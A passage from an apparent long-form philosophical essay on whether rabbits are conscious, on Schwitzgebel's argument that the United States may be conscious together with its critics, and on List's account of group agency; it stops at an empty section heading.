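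Much simpler animals can also learn across a gap, including honeybees, fruit flies and a worm with only 302 neurons, according to *Trace conditioning*, a 2026 review by Rivi, Ponkshe and colleagues. *Fishnition*, an article on consciousness in fish, calls it counterintuitive that such a basic kind of learning could be enough to show that an animal is conscious. A defender of the link between this learning and consciousness can answer that worms and people may bridge the gap in different ways. This answer supports the case for rabbits more than the case for bees, because rabbits rely on the same parts of the brain as people do.

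### From trace learning to experience

Suppose that, despite these doubts, people cannot learn in trace conditioning unless they know that the tone predicts the puff. Rabbits learn the same thing and need the same brain areas to learn it, so it would be reasonable to think that they also know, in some sense, that the puff is coming.

Trace conditioning is at best evidence that rabbits have access to a piece of information. The "unaware" people in these experiments were awake, heard the tones and felt the puffs, but did not notice that one predicted the other. The experiments therefore compared conscious people who knew about this relationship with conscious people who did not. To conclude that rabbits have experiences, we have to assume that a creature cannot have this kind of access without experiencing anything.

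The effects of brain damage also do not show whether rabbits have experiences. Amnesic patients fail at trace conditioning because they cannot form the kind of memory it requires, and nobody doubts that they are conscious. So a rabbit that fails without its hippocampus has lost a form of memory, but may still feel the puff of air as it did before.

Trace conditioning still strengthens the argument from similarity, making it modestly more likely that rabbits are conscious. It shows that rabbits and people share a fairly demanding ability and the brain areas that support it. People who show this ability can usually say what is about to happen.

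### What the theories imply

Global workspace theory probably implies that rabbits are conscious. In trace conditioning, a rabbit can hold information about a tone for half a second, connect it with a puff of air and use it to time a blink. *Pain anticipation* attributes trace conditioning in people to the kind of network the theory describes, including frontal and parietal areas. Rabbits have a smaller and simpler version of this network, so whether the theory counts them as conscious depends on how much broadcasting it requires.

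If Block is right that recurrent activity in sensory areas produces visual experience, a rabbit with such activity sees the hawk consciously. Integrated information theory also seems to imply that rabbits have experiences, because a rabbit's cortex is full of parts that affect one another. But the theory also implies that some things hardly anyone thinks are conscious have experiences, which weakens its support for the claim that rabbits do.

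Rabbits are much less likely to have experiences under higher-order theory, because the rabbit would have to represent itself as seeing the hawk. A demanding version of the theory requires a "theory of mind", the ability to think about mental states as such. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* notes that scientists still debate whether even chimpanzees have this ability. A less demanding version might require only that the brain keep track of how reliable its own signals are, which a rabbit's brain may well do.

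The philosopher Peter Carruthers once defended a demanding version, under which few animals are likely to have experiences. In *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much*, he argues that experience may do almost nothing in the human mind, so lacking it would not make animals' minds radically different from ours.

The accounts of consciousness most likely to exclude rabbits are those that make experience depend on abilities beyond perceiving the world and acting in it. Some require language, perhaps on the view that a creature can be conscious only of what it can put into words. These accounts exclude newborn babies as well as rabbits. Their defenders also have to explain how people who lose their language after a stroke and later recover it can describe what they felt in the meantime. Nobody has shown that experience requires such additional abilities, and it would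 be hard to show from human evidence because nearly all adults have them.

Illusionists have to ask instead whether a rabbit's brain creates the same illusion as a human brain does. It may not, even if the rabbit reacts to the hawk much as a person would.

### Experience in the brainstem

All these theories locate consciousness mainly in the cortex. An older idea is that its most basic form arises in the brainstem, which connects the rest of the brain to the spinal cord. If so, rabbits are very likely to be conscious, because the brainstem differs less between vertebrates than most other parts of the brain.

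*Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness* (Dolan, 2026) describes a new paper that argues for this idea. The paper cites a 2007 review which argued that children born without a cortex still show awareness and emotion, and a patient who could feel pain despite extensive damage to the cortical areas that most researchers associate with pain. Electrical stimulation of the cortex can make people see lights or hear sounds but almost never causes pain. In rats, disrupting one small spot in the brainstem with a tiny amount of anaesthetic seems to remove consciousness.

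None of this shows that the brainstem produces experience by itself. It might keep the cortex running without having any experiences, just as a wall switch controls a lamp without producing light. The patient who felt pain still had other areas of cortex that might have been responsible. The children are the most striking evidence, but they cannot report what they feel. Observers infer their experiences from smiles, cries and other behaviour, as we do with rabbits, so someone who rejects the inference for rabbits is unlikely to accept it for these children.

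The paper also uses "phenomenal consciousness" more narrowly than Block does. Dolan explains that the authors mean the underlying feeling of existing as an observer, and count particular sights and sounds as access consciousness. Block counts the look of a red apple as phenomenal too. The brainstem might therefore produce this feeling of existing, or pain, even if visual experience requires the cortex.

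*What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* uses learning in animals without a forebrain as evidence that simple conditioning does not require experience. This common inference is weaker if the brainstem is enough for experience, because these animals may then have felt something.

### LeDoux on fear

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux is known for tracing the circuits through which rats learn to freeze at a sound that predicts a shock. He has long argued that scientists should not call the activity of these circuits "fear", because the circuits can detect threats and prepare the body to respond without any experience. He thinks people feel afraid when other parts of the brain represent what is happening to them. He also thinks animals' defensive behaviour is poor evidence of what they feel, though he doesn't claim that they feel nothing.

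The experiments with hidden faces and spiders support LeDoux's argument to some extent, because people's bodies reacted to pictures they said they had not seen. The rabbit's dash for its burrow is therefore weaker evidence of terror than it looks. But these experiments rely on people's reports to show that there was no experience, and Block would object that people may experience more than they can report. LeDoux's argument also concerns only one kind of behaviour, so it doesn't show that rabbits lack experiences or that no other evidence could suggest they have them.

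### Markers and the New York Declaration

To study animal experience without first choosing a theory of consciousness, researchers often look for *markers*, features of behaviour or the brain that they take as evidence of experience but not as proof. They usually identify things people do better when conscious of a stimulus, then test whether an animal can do them too. Dung (2022) argues that such analogies between people and animals strengthen a test, though each analogy has limits.

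A single marker is weak evidence of consciousness. *Animal sentience* makes this point about trace conditioning in honeybees, which may be able to learn across a gap between stimuli without conscious perception. The evidence would be stronger if the same animal had other abilities that consciousness makes easier in people. One example is *rapid reversal learning*, in which an animal quickly adjusts when two signals swap meanings. Speed matters because even cats without a forebrain can slowly learn such a swap, as *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* notes.

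Rivi and colleagues suggest a closer way to study how an animal learns. Distractions during the gap between stimuli disrupt trace conditioning in flies and bees, as they do in people. Bekinschtein and colleagues describe a similar result in mice, in which flashing lights impaired trace conditioning but not delay conditioning. These findings suggest that the animals have to pay attention to keep the first stimulus in mind. They are evidence of consciousness only to the extent that attention and consciousness occur together, which is disputed.

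In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers issued the *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*. It says there is "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates. Rabbits are mammals, so the stronger claim covers them. Scientific American reported that the declaration also calls ignoring that possibility irresponsible in decisions that affect an animal. Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, sees the declaration as a sign that scientists are moving closer to the general public, who seldom doubt that their pets have feelings.

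More than 280 researchers initially signed the declaration, and the number later rose to 480. The philosopher Kristin Andrews, who helped launch it, says its purpose was to show broad agreement, which a review article by a few authors could not do. A critic in The Transmitter called the declaration a "broad overstatement" that could harm research. The signatures show that many experts find the evidence convincing, but anyone who doubts that the markers indicate experience can still reasonably ask for better markers.

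Most philosophers also accept that some animals are conscious. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports how about 1,090 philosophers answered a question in the 2020 PhilPapers survey about which groups have at least some conscious members. These are the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer, and the percentages who rejected or leaned against it.

| Group | Conscious | Not conscious |
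|---|---|---|
| Cats | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Newborn babies | 84.3% | 4.9% |
| Fish | 65.3% | 14.7% |
| Flies | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| Worms | 24.2% | 46.6% |
| Plants | 7.2% | 79.7% |
| AI systems in 2020 | 3.4% | 82.4% |
| Fundamental particles | 2.0% | 89.1% |

The survey did not ask about rabbits, but there is no obvious reason to accept that cats are conscious and deny that rabbits are. Support was lower for animals less like people, so most philosophers seem to rely on some version of the argument from similarity. Surprisingly, slightly more of them accepted consciousness in cats than in newborn babies.

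### Andrews's proposal

Andrews thinks that markers are the wrong way to find out which animals are conscious. In *All animals are conscious* (2024), she argues that researchers can find markers even in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, so they must accept that the worm is conscious, reject those markers, or give up using markers for this purpose. Andrews chooses the last option. She thinks that answering the question requires a well-supported theory of consciousness, and that scientists are more likely to find one if they start by assuming that all animals are conscious. They could then ask *how* an animal is conscious and study the simplest cases.

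Her three options leave out the possibility that a marker makes consciousness in worms more likely but still improbable. Suppose someone initially gives rabbits a 70% chance of being conscious and worms a 1% chance, and that a marker is three times as likely in a conscious animal as in one that is not. Finding the marker in both raises the figure to about 88% for rabbits and about 3% for worms. The numbers are invented, but someone who reasons this way can take the same evidence seriously in both animals and still doubt that worms feel anything.

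Andrews could fairly ask where the 70% and the 1% came from. They probably come from the argument from similarity, which she thinks needs a theory behind it. But if researchers assume that worms are conscious when they are not, and use them to work out the basis of experience, they will build a theory on the wrong examples. The philosopher Mike Dacey would avoid treating any answer as the default. For rabbits, the starting assumption matters much less, because the markers and Andrews's proposal lead to the same conclusion.

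### Carruthers and the missing fact

Carruthers later gave up the view that few animals have experiences. He now accepts global workspace theory and thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether rabbits have experiences, for a more specific reason than the general vagueness of words.

1. In people, phenomenal consciousness is the broadcasting of perceptual information throughout the mind, and nothing more.
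2. People apply the concept of phenomenal consciousness by recognising their own experiences, and in them a state either is or is not conscious.
3. Animal minds resemble human minds in some respects and not in others, so their version of broadcasting resembles ours only partly.
4. Partial resemblance cannot make it true that an animal's state is "partly" conscious, because the concept does not allow for degrees.
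5. Nothing else about the animal could settle the question, so there is no fact to discover.

In *The Positive Semantic Argument*, Carruthers considers settling the question by asking whether a monkey would recognise its own states as conscious if it had the right concepts. But a monkey that could reflect on its mind in this way would have a much more human mind, so its answer would not tell us about the monkey as it is. He accepts that the same reasoning applies to human infants. In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, he adds that we cannot count all perception as conscious, because people perceive some things unconsciously.

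In *The problem of animal consciousness*, Carruthers (2018) argues that once someone knows how a chicken or a honeybee works, calling it conscious adds only a label. He wants researchers to study how animals' minds work and to ask how much minds like these matter morally.

*Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* finds a double standard in Carruthers's argument. People ordinarily think that consciousness does not come in degrees and that there is always a fact about whether a creature has it. Carruthers keeps the first belief and gives up the second, but someone could just as well keep the second and accept that consciousness comes in degrees. The article also argues that scientists may yet find a core broadcasting mechanism that an animal either has or lacks. Black, in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, thinks that Carruthers's reasoning would also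 imply that there are no facts about human consciousness, which would be a good reason to reject his argument.

Nobody knows whether there is a core mechanism, but if there is, rabbits are good candidates for having it, because they are mammals that rely on the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex to connect a tone with a later puff of air. Carruthers's argument is more persuasive about honeybees, whose brains share much less with ours.

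## The argument from rabbits to a conscious United States

If rabbits have experiences, a creature can be conscious without having language or being especially clever. Schwitzgebel starts from this point in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (published online in 2014 and in print in 2015), and he means the title literally. He argues that, if materialism is true, the United States probably has a stream of experience over and above the experiences of the people in it. By "the United States" he means a concrete thing, spread across a continent, with people as some or all of its parts.

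1. Rabbits are conscious.
2. Naturally evolved aliens that behaved much as people do would be conscious too, however strange their bodies.
3. Such aliens could have bodies scattered across space, or smaller animals in place of brain cells, so neither of these things prevents a being from having experiences.
4. Since rabbits are conscious without being very intelligent, a group could be conscious without being very intelligent either.
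5. The United States is at least as sophisticated as a rabbit in the respects that materialists cite when they explain why brains produce experience.
6. Therefore, if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

Some alternatives to materialism avoid the conclusion, but not all. Chalmers is not a materialist, but he thinks that laws of nature tie experience to how a system is organised, so Schwitzgebel believes that much the same argument applies to Chalmers's view.

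### Supersquids and antheads

To support the premises about aliens, Schwitzgebel invents two species. The *Sirian supersquids* live in the oceans of a distant planet and are as intelligent as people. They write about their dreams and emotions and argue about the nature of consciousness. A supersquid's brain lies mostly in its thousand tentacles, which communicate by light instead of slow chemical nerves. It can detach tentacles to hunt while they keep exchanging signals, so it still thinks as one mind when parts of its brain are far apart. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be mere prejudice, which he calls "contiguism", to deny that this creature is conscious because it isn't all in one piece.

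Schwitzgebel imagines aliens called *Antarean antheads*, which look like woolly mammoths. They visit Earth, learn our languages, take jobs, win elections and enjoy Shakespeare, though they think at about a tenth of our speed. Instead of neurons, each anthead has ten million insects in its head and hump. Each insect is a fraction of a millimetre across and has its own senses and nervous system. No insect knows anything about Shakespeare, and the anthead's intelligence comes from the way the insects interact. People who had worked beside an anthead for years would surely think it was conscious. Schwitzgebel sees no good reason for a materialist among them to change their mind after learning about the insects.

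Both species have less intelligent relatives. A squidbit is about as intelligent as a rabbit, and when a predator chases it, it shoots its limbs off in all directions and hides its head. We may think rabbits are conscious because of how they behave or because their bodies resemble ours. A supersquid could give the same reasons for thinking squidbits are conscious. Schwitzgebel then imagines that over many generations the squidbit's head shrinks until it only produces new limbs, and the limbs start living together in a hive. The animal becomes a colony, with no obvious point at which it stops being an individual.

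The supersquid is a convincing case because its detached tentacles work together as closely as they did when attached, despite the distance. The antheads are more relevant, since a country also consists of animals, but they support the argument less. Schwitzgebel specifies that the insects respond to the effects of their neighbours' individual nerve impulses, so an anthead's head is much like a brain with unusually elaborate neurons. The example is a reason to think that a conscious being could have animals as its parts, but it is weak evidence about animals as loosely connected as the citizens of a country.

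### Comparing a country with a brain

Schwitzgebel lists the features materialists usually cite to explain what is special about brains. Brains process a great deal of information, pursue goals flexibly, represent the world and themselves, monitor their own activity, and have a long history of interacting with their surroundings.

Schwitzgebel finds all of this in the United States. The country responded to the attacks of September 2001 through many branches of government and the population at large. Its army goes around mountains, its spies located Osama bin Laden, and it watches the sky for dangerous asteroids. The Census Bureau counts the population, the Pentagon monitors its own actions, and the State Department announces the country's position on foreign affairs. He doubts that a hamster shows more intelligence or coordination.

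To the objection that a country is not an organism, Schwitzgebel replies that a well-made android wouldn't be one either, and that people would not lose consciousness if they gave up reproducing. He adds that a country resembles an organism more than one might think. Farmers and lorry drivers feed it, doctors repair it, and soldiers defend it. It can even reproduce by splitting, as Great Britain did when it lost its American colonies. The last comparison is a stretch, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because nobody has shown that only organisms have experiences.

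Schwitzgebel also tries to show that Americans exchange enough information. He starts with the number of people and the number of light-sensitive cells in a human eye. Most Americans spend their time looking at things that people have made or done, so he counts one three-hundredth of what these cells receive as information passed between people.

United States: 3 × 10⁸ people × 10⁸ cells ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴ links

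Brain: 10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each = 10¹⁴ connections

The match depends on the number 300, which doesn't come from any measurement. The calculation also counts cells in people's eyes, about 330,000 per person, rather than connections between people. All of those cells may be receiving light from a single face, or from a wall someone painted ten years ago. The eye sends its signals through only about a million nerve fibres, so counting fibres instead of cells would cut the total a hundredfold.

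Speed also matters. A connection in the brain can carry several hundred signals a second, for a peak of more than 10¹⁶ a second across the whole brain. Schwitzgebel supposes that one American in 300 is watching online video at a megabit per second, which comes to 10¹² bits a second. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the brain's peak, but neurons seldom fire at their peak rate, and Americans do many things besides watch video.

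Schwitzgebel does not need the numbers to match, since a mouse has fewer than 10⁸ neurons and is presumably conscious. He also thinks quantity is not enough, because a huge computer download would not have experiences. Even a measure of how well a system *integrates* information may give strange results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that, under integrated information theory, a simple error-correcting circuit would be far more conscious than a person if it were large enough. Tononi wrote a 14-page rebuttal, which Aaronson published in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. The estimate is therefore useful only against the objection that too little information passes between Americans for the question to arise.

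### Language and biology

Someone could reject the first premise by holding that consciousness requires language. Schwitzgebel replies that this might not exclude the United States, because the country issues threats and statements to which other countries respond. (To eliminativists, who deny that even people are conscious, he replies that the United States has whatever people and rabbits have instead.)

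The rabbit premise matters because it lowers the standard that a country has to meet. The imaginary aliens are as intelligent as people, so without the rabbit premise Schwitzgebel would have to show that the United States is about as sophisticated as a person. Carruthers holds that there is no fact about whether rabbits are conscious, because their minds only partly resemble ours. If so, there is presumably no fact about the United States either, which makes this view a bigger problem for Schwitzgebel than the language requirement.

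Philosophers who think that consciousness depends on biology can reject the premise about aliens. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block imagines a body just like yours on the outside, with a group of little men in its hollow head. Lights on the wall show what the senses detect, buttons move the muscles, and a card on a noticeboard shows the system's current state. Each man follows one simple rule. For example, when the card shows a G and a certain light comes on, one man presses a certain button and changes the card to an M. If the rules are right, the body behaves exactly as you would.

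*Introduction*, by Pautz and Stoljar, quotes a more famous version, in which a billion people in China do the same job. They communicate by two-way radio with one another and with an artificial body, and satellites display the system's current state for everyone to see. For perhaps an hour, the whole system could work just as your mind does. Block thinks there is at least an initial reason to doubt that it would feel anything. He uses such cases to argue that functionalists must either define mental states so loosely that they attribute minds to systems that have none, or so strictly that they deny minds to creatures that have them.

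According to *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987), Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that an adequate model of a mind would need at least 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ little men, and that our intuitions about such a crowd are worth little because nobody can picture it. But the reply assumes that each man follows a single rule, and Block's doubt would remain if each man imitated a neuron instead.

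In Block's nation of China thought experiment, a billion people copy the workings of a particular mind. Nobody has organized Americans to do this, so a functionalist could accept that the nation of China would have experiences and still deny that the United States has any.

John Searle, who also ties consciousness to biology, thinks that no arrangement of beer cans, wire and windmills could be conscious. He allows that something other than neurons might produce consciousness if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he doesn't say which powers these are. Schwitzgebel objects that Block and Searle rely on common sense, and that by common sense we would also judge friendly, talkative Martians to be conscious, whatever they had in their heads. He adds that the universe is vast and may contain many kinds of intelligent beings, and that it would be strange if only those with neurons had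 experiences.

This is a good reason to think that some aliens without neurons are conscious. It doesn't show that every alien who behaves intelligently is conscious. The argument needs antheads in particular to be conscious, because they connect ordinary individuals with groups. If experience depends on some physical process that occurs in neurons and could also occur in other kinds of cell, a crowd of insects might lack that process. Nobody has identified such a process, but materialists who suspect that there is one can doubt the premise about aliens without being chauvinists.

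### Conscious beings inside conscious beings

An *anti-nesting principle* is a rule that a conscious being cannot have other conscious beings as parts. It would rule out a conscious United States, since Americans are conscious. Materialists could use it to reject the argument quickly if they had a reason to believe it.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam adopted such a rule in the 1960s. He was a functionalist about pain, but he made an exception for anything with parts that could feel pain separately. According to Schwitzgebel, Putnam's only reason was to avoid having to say that a swarm of bees might feel pain as a single creature. Block replied with another thought experiment. Suppose that tiny conscious creatures enter your brain and one of them takes over the work of a neuron. You would behave exactly as before, but under Putnam's rule you would no longer be conscious.

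Tononi built a similar rule into integrated information theory. Under his *exclusion postulate*, when one information-integrating system contains another, only the one that integrates more is conscious. If a single brain integrates more information than the whole country, people are conscious and the United States is not.

Schwitzgebel imagines an election with enough ballot measures, organised in the right way, for the electorate as a whole to integrate more information than any voter's brain. The voters would then all lose consciousness. Because one amount either exceeds another or doesn't, this would happen at an exact point, and counting a single postal ballot could trigger it. The voters would notice nothing and go on describing their experiences as usual.

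Tononi defends the postulate partly because it is simple and partly because it seems absurd to say that two people in conversation create a third mind. Schwitzgebel answers that Tononi cannot appeal to common sense, since his own theory implies that even a light sensor is a little conscious. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, also objects that the postulate requires abandoning the attractive principle that beings with similar behaviour, self-reports, sophistication and evolutionary history should not differ radically in whether they are conscious. Most of his replies to critics rely on some form of this principle.

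Schwitzgebel explains in his later book that anti-nesting principles easily conflict with it because some make a being's consciousness depend on larger systems that the being may know nothing about, while others make it depend on parts too small to affect anything the being does. Still, this is only a moderate problem for Tononi. Schwitzgebel's own conclusion is bizarre, and a materialist who has to accept something bizarre may prefer an odd result about an imaginary election to one about a real country.

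Rejecting anti-nesting principles raises other problems. Schwitzgebel (2020), in *The Nesting Problem for Theories of Consciousness*, points out that most criteria for consciousness might also apply to parts of a person. The gut, for instance, has about half a billion neurons, and the visual cortex processes a great deal of information by itself. A theorist must either accept that these parts may have their own experiences or explain why they don't. University of Oslo's *The Integrated Information Theory (IIT)* summarises a proposal to put the exclusion postulate on a new basis. It adds that rival theories must also take a position on whether conscious systems can overlap, and seem to have no firmer grounds for it.

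### Kammerer's refined principle

Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, proposes a narrower rule. It applies when a whole seems to have some conscious state, such as anger at a neighbouring country, and one of its parts does a job that meets two conditions:

- the part can do this job only if it has conscious thoughts about the whole;
- unless some part did a job of this kind, the whole would not have the organisation that makes it seem to have the state.

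Kammerer says that in such a case the whole does not have the state. Under this rule, antheads can be conscious, because the insects have no thoughts about the mammoth and neurons could do the insects' work. The rule also allows consciousness in Block's case of the tiny creatures, since an ordinary neuron could do what they do. But it excludes the United States, because presidents, soldiers and voters think about their country, and the country could not go to war or sign treaties if nobody thought about it.

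Kammerer bases the rule on the more general idea that we should not attribute a mind to something when the minds of others already explain its behaviour. Nobody thinks a puppet is conscious, however lifelike its movements, because the puppeteer accounts for them.

Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, calls Kammerer's defence of an anti-nesting principle the best he has seen, but raises three concerns. One is that it allows for other conscious groups, as Kammerer accepts. It may even allow for a conscious United States, if people talking about the country mean its government or territory rather than the scattered thing Schwitzgebel means. This point about reference is weak, because people can think about something without knowing its exact boundaries. The point about other groups is stronger. Food reaches New York every day because millions of people buy,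 sell and drive lorries, and hardly any of them need to think about the United States to do so. Kammerer's rule gives no reason to deny that a system of this kind has experiences.

Another concern is that, under Kammerer's rule, a group's experiences could come and go with its members' moods. Suppose Leo manages video feeds from the ocean floor, through which a conscious group sees. On Monday he knows nothing about the group. On Tuesday he learns about it and carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and keeps working only because he doesn't want the group to go blind. His job now seems to require a thought about the group, so under the rule the group stops seeing the ocean floor, although the feeds arrive as usual. On Thursday Leo feels better and the group sees again.

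Kammerer could answer that the job never required such a thought, since Leo did it well without one on Monday. Schwitzgebel replies that hardly any job would then require one, because functionalists think that any task can be broken down into steps that need no consciousness. But functionalists also think that enough simple steps, organised to do a president's job, would together make up a mind that thinks about the country, so Kammerer's rule withstands this objection better than Schwitzgebel suggests.

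Schwitzgebel also suspects that the rule exists only to produce the desired answer. If we should not attribute minds where a lower-level explanation will do, we might have to deny that people are conscious, because we can explain people's behavior by the activity of their cells. Sometimes the simplest explanation is also about the group. For example, an army might land at a certain place because it offers the clearest route to the capital, and explaining the landing through every soldier's motives would be far more complicated.

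The comparison with cells misses part of Kammerer's point, because a neuron doesn't have thoughts about the person it belongs to. The puppet example shows that we already discount signs of intelligence when we know they come from someone else's mind. That is a reason to treat the signs as poor evidence of experience, but Kammerer goes further and concludes that the experience is absent. Schwitzgebel reasonably asks why a whole should lose an experience because one of its parts is thinking about it. Kammerer's reasoning better supports caution about the evidence than a rule about which things can be conscious.

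### Whether the intelligence belongs to the country

Several philosophers objected to the premise that the United States has the right features. Fred Dretske, who explained consciousness in terms of representation, suggested to Schwitzgebel that the country's representations depend on the people in it. A column of mercury represents the temperature only because people use it as a thermometer, and nobody thinks this makes the mercury conscious. In a 1995 book, Dretske had contrasted natural representations with those that depend on a thing's designers, builders and users. After corresponding with Schwitzgebel about groups, he broadened the second kind to include representations that depend on anyone else.

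Schwitzgebel answers that people who use a thermometer are outside it, whereas citizens are parts of their country, as insects are parts of an anthead. But a representation inside a whole does not necessarily belong to the whole. Schwitzgebel accepts that a car and its driver presumably do not form a second conscious being, although the driver is part of the combination and steers it intelligently. He says that the parts must be "properly integrated", and his critics want to know how much integration this takes.

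Chalmers raised, without endorsing it, the related objection that the United States may owe its abilities mainly to the cleverness of individual people and only slightly to the connections between them. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers*, illustrates this with a creature that has two little people in its head instead of a brain, who control it together by talking very fast. The creature seems to contain only their two minds.

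Schwitzgebel says the objection succeeds only if the United States has no complex abilities that come mainly from the connections between people, which would be hard to show. The daily supply of food to a city looks like one such ability, since nobody plans all of it. The objection also requires that no conscious being could get its abilities mainly from clever parts. Yet a rabbit may detect a snake largely through its visual system, which then alerts the rest of the brain. In global workspace theory, specialised systems normally do most of the processing and broadcast the results.

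Kammerer points out the difference that nobody thinks these specialised systems have conscious thoughts about the person. Schwitzgebel's reply shows that clever parts don't in themselves rule out consciousness, but not that the connections between Americans are rich enough to produce experience. He notes that the country has 300 million members and the imaginary creature has two, but this is another argument from quantity.

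The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that consciousness stays inside the head because it requires different parts of the brain to work in close synchrony, exchanging a lot of information very quickly. Clark was writing about whether the mind extends into notebooks and other tools, but his requirement would also rule out a conscious country. Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine planet-sized aliens whose thoughts take hours to cross their brains, or people who turn out to process information one step at a time. He thinks it would be arbitrary to deny that they were conscious if they talked and behaved as intelligently as we do.

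This reply assumes that behaviour is a better guide than inner workings, which a critic of the premise about aliens need not accept. A materialist critic could adopt Clark's requirement because of evidence from human brains, for instance if people always lost consciousness when the synchrony broke down. Such evidence could not show that every possible mind requires synchrony, but it would give the critic a reason for the requirement other than excluding the United States.

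Dennett thought it would be more unhelpful than plainly false to call the United States conscious, because the country is organised so differently from a person that the word would lead people to expect similarities that aren't there. Schwitzgebel replies that we can use the word and be careful about what we infer from it. For example, an angry country can impose an embargo but can't feel blood rush to its head, and he doesn't claim to know what imposing an embargo feels like. But if a country is very unlike the cases from which people learned the word "conscious", Papineau would say there may be no fact about whether the word applies. If there is no such fact, careful inference can't settle whether the country is conscious.

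### Three readings of the argument

Schwitzgebel (2012) left open what to conclude from the article when he announced a draft of it in *New Paper in Draft*. In the published version, he suggests three possibilities. The argument may support the view that the United States is conscious. It may challenge materialists to find a criterion that includes rabbits and intelligent aliens but excludes the United States. Or it may be a reason to distrust theories that claim to cover every possible mind. People can reach different conclusions because they may be more confident in a theory, in common sense about countries, or in neither.

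The features that Schwitzgebel lists support group experience only if they are enough to produce experience, and materialists seldom say that they are. Most scientific theories of consciousness concern human brains, or at most vertebrate brains, and few materialists have discussed groups. Schwitzgebel applied the theories of Dretske, Dennett, Tononi and Nicholas Humphrey, and thought that on the most natural interpretation all four implied that the United States was conscious. All four theorists disagreed, though about half of the philosophers who answered his emails did not rule out the possibility.

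The features could instead be *evidence* of experience, as they are in animals. But the United States contains more than 300 million intelligent beings whose actions could explain its behavior, while a rabbit contains none. The country would defend itself, issue statements and count its population whether or not it had any experiences of its own, so these activities are much weaker evidence of experience than similar ones would be in an animal.

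Distrust of universal theories of consciousness is reasonable up to a point. The premises about aliens rest on judgements about creatures that nobody has met, and scientists can study rabbits without deciding whether antheads are conscious. But the United States exists, so setting aside imaginary cases doesn't settle whether it is conscious. Schwitzgebel says that readers who dislike the aliens can skip them and ask directly whether the country has the features that researchers treat as signs of consciousness.

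Given these objections, the argument is strongest when read as a challenge to materialists. That reading requires only that the usual descriptions of what makes brains conscious be too loose. The critics' replies support this, because they could exclude the United States only by adding that the parts must work in close synchrony, that representations must not be borrowed, or that the whole must not depend on its parts' thoughts about it. Any of these conditions might be right, but none yet has much support apart from the cases it was meant to settle. Requiring close and rapid interaction looks the most promising, because researchers can test it on people who are falling asleep, waking up or going under an anaesthetic.

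## Collective awareness without collective experience

Philosophers who deny that the United States has experiences can still say that it knows things and pursues goals. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in a 2011 book that a company, a court or a state can be an agent in its own right. In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2015), List adds that such groups can be aware of things but probably experience little or nothing.

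### A view that most members reject

Suppose three engineers have to decide whether to close a bridge. They agree that it should close if heavy lorries use it and its girders are corroded, and otherwise stay open.

| | Do heavy lorries use it? | Are the girders corroded? | Should it close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

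Each engineer is consistent, but the majority votes contradict the rule that all three accept. If the committee votes on the last question, the bridge stays open, although a majority accepts each of the two conditions for closing it. If it votes on the first two questions and draws the conclusion from them, it closes the bridge against the judgement of two of its three members. With three conditions, a committee can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Schwitzgebel (2019), in *Flavors of Group Consciousness*, describes this as a favourite example of Pettit's, in which each of three claims has two supporters but nobody believes all three.

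Legal theorists noticed the problem in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that it will arise for any group that declares purposes and tries to act on them. Such a group builds up a record of judgements, and eventually a majority will favour something that conflicts with the record. If the group always followed the majority, it would contradict itself, and nobody could rely on what it said. Pettit concludes that these groups have to reason consistently as groups, even when this means overruling their members, and that this makes them subjects with beliefs and intentions.

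The example shows that counting what a committee's members think does not always reveal what the committee thinks. But the members' votes and the committee's procedure together still determine the result, and Ann, Ben and Carla themselves notice the contradiction and decide what to do about it. Whether the committee is an agent therefore depends on how much one's definition of an agent requires.

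For List, an agent needs only states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. The company that owns a supermarket is an agent by this definition, but the shoppers who happen to be inside are not. Two people carrying a piano downstairs act together, but they need no third set of beliefs and desires besides their own. List also points out that economists successfully explain what firms do by treating them as agents, and he thinks we should provisionally accept that the things our best theories refer to exist. Someone with Mach's attitude to atoms would reply that a theory can be useful even if some of the things it refers to don't exist. This dispute matters little for consciousness, because List allows that even a thermostat might be an agent in a very basic sense.

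### What a group can be aware of

Block's notion of access fits the bridge committee well. The committee can use the finding that the girders are corroded as a premise in its reasoning, acts on it, and reports it in the minutes. List gives the example of the FBI, which can be aware of some facts in an investigation and unaware of others. An organisation can also turn its attention to something, as when a scandal leads it to adopt a new code of conduct. Some organisations, though not nations, even have something like sleep. List's example is a university that shuts its offices for the holidays, answers emails automatically, and resumes work only in an emergency.

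List means this literally. He uses "awareness" to mean what a system can do with information, so a group that can do these things is aware. But a group may contain information it cannot access. If one engineer knows that a girder has cracked and tells nobody, that knowledge has no effect on what the organisation decides. Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, suggests that a group could be aware of the most common age among its members when each member knows only their own. That seems right only once someone has collected the ages, or the group has some other way of using them.

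A group can have awareness without experience only if the two are separable. Cohen and Dennett hold that experience is inseparable from functions such as attention and memory, so they could not easily say that a company performs all the relevant functions but feels nothing. To deny that it has experience, they would have to find something missing in how it performs those functions. List follows Chalmers in treating experience as something beyond the functions, so he needs a separate argument about whether groups have it.

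### List's case against group experience

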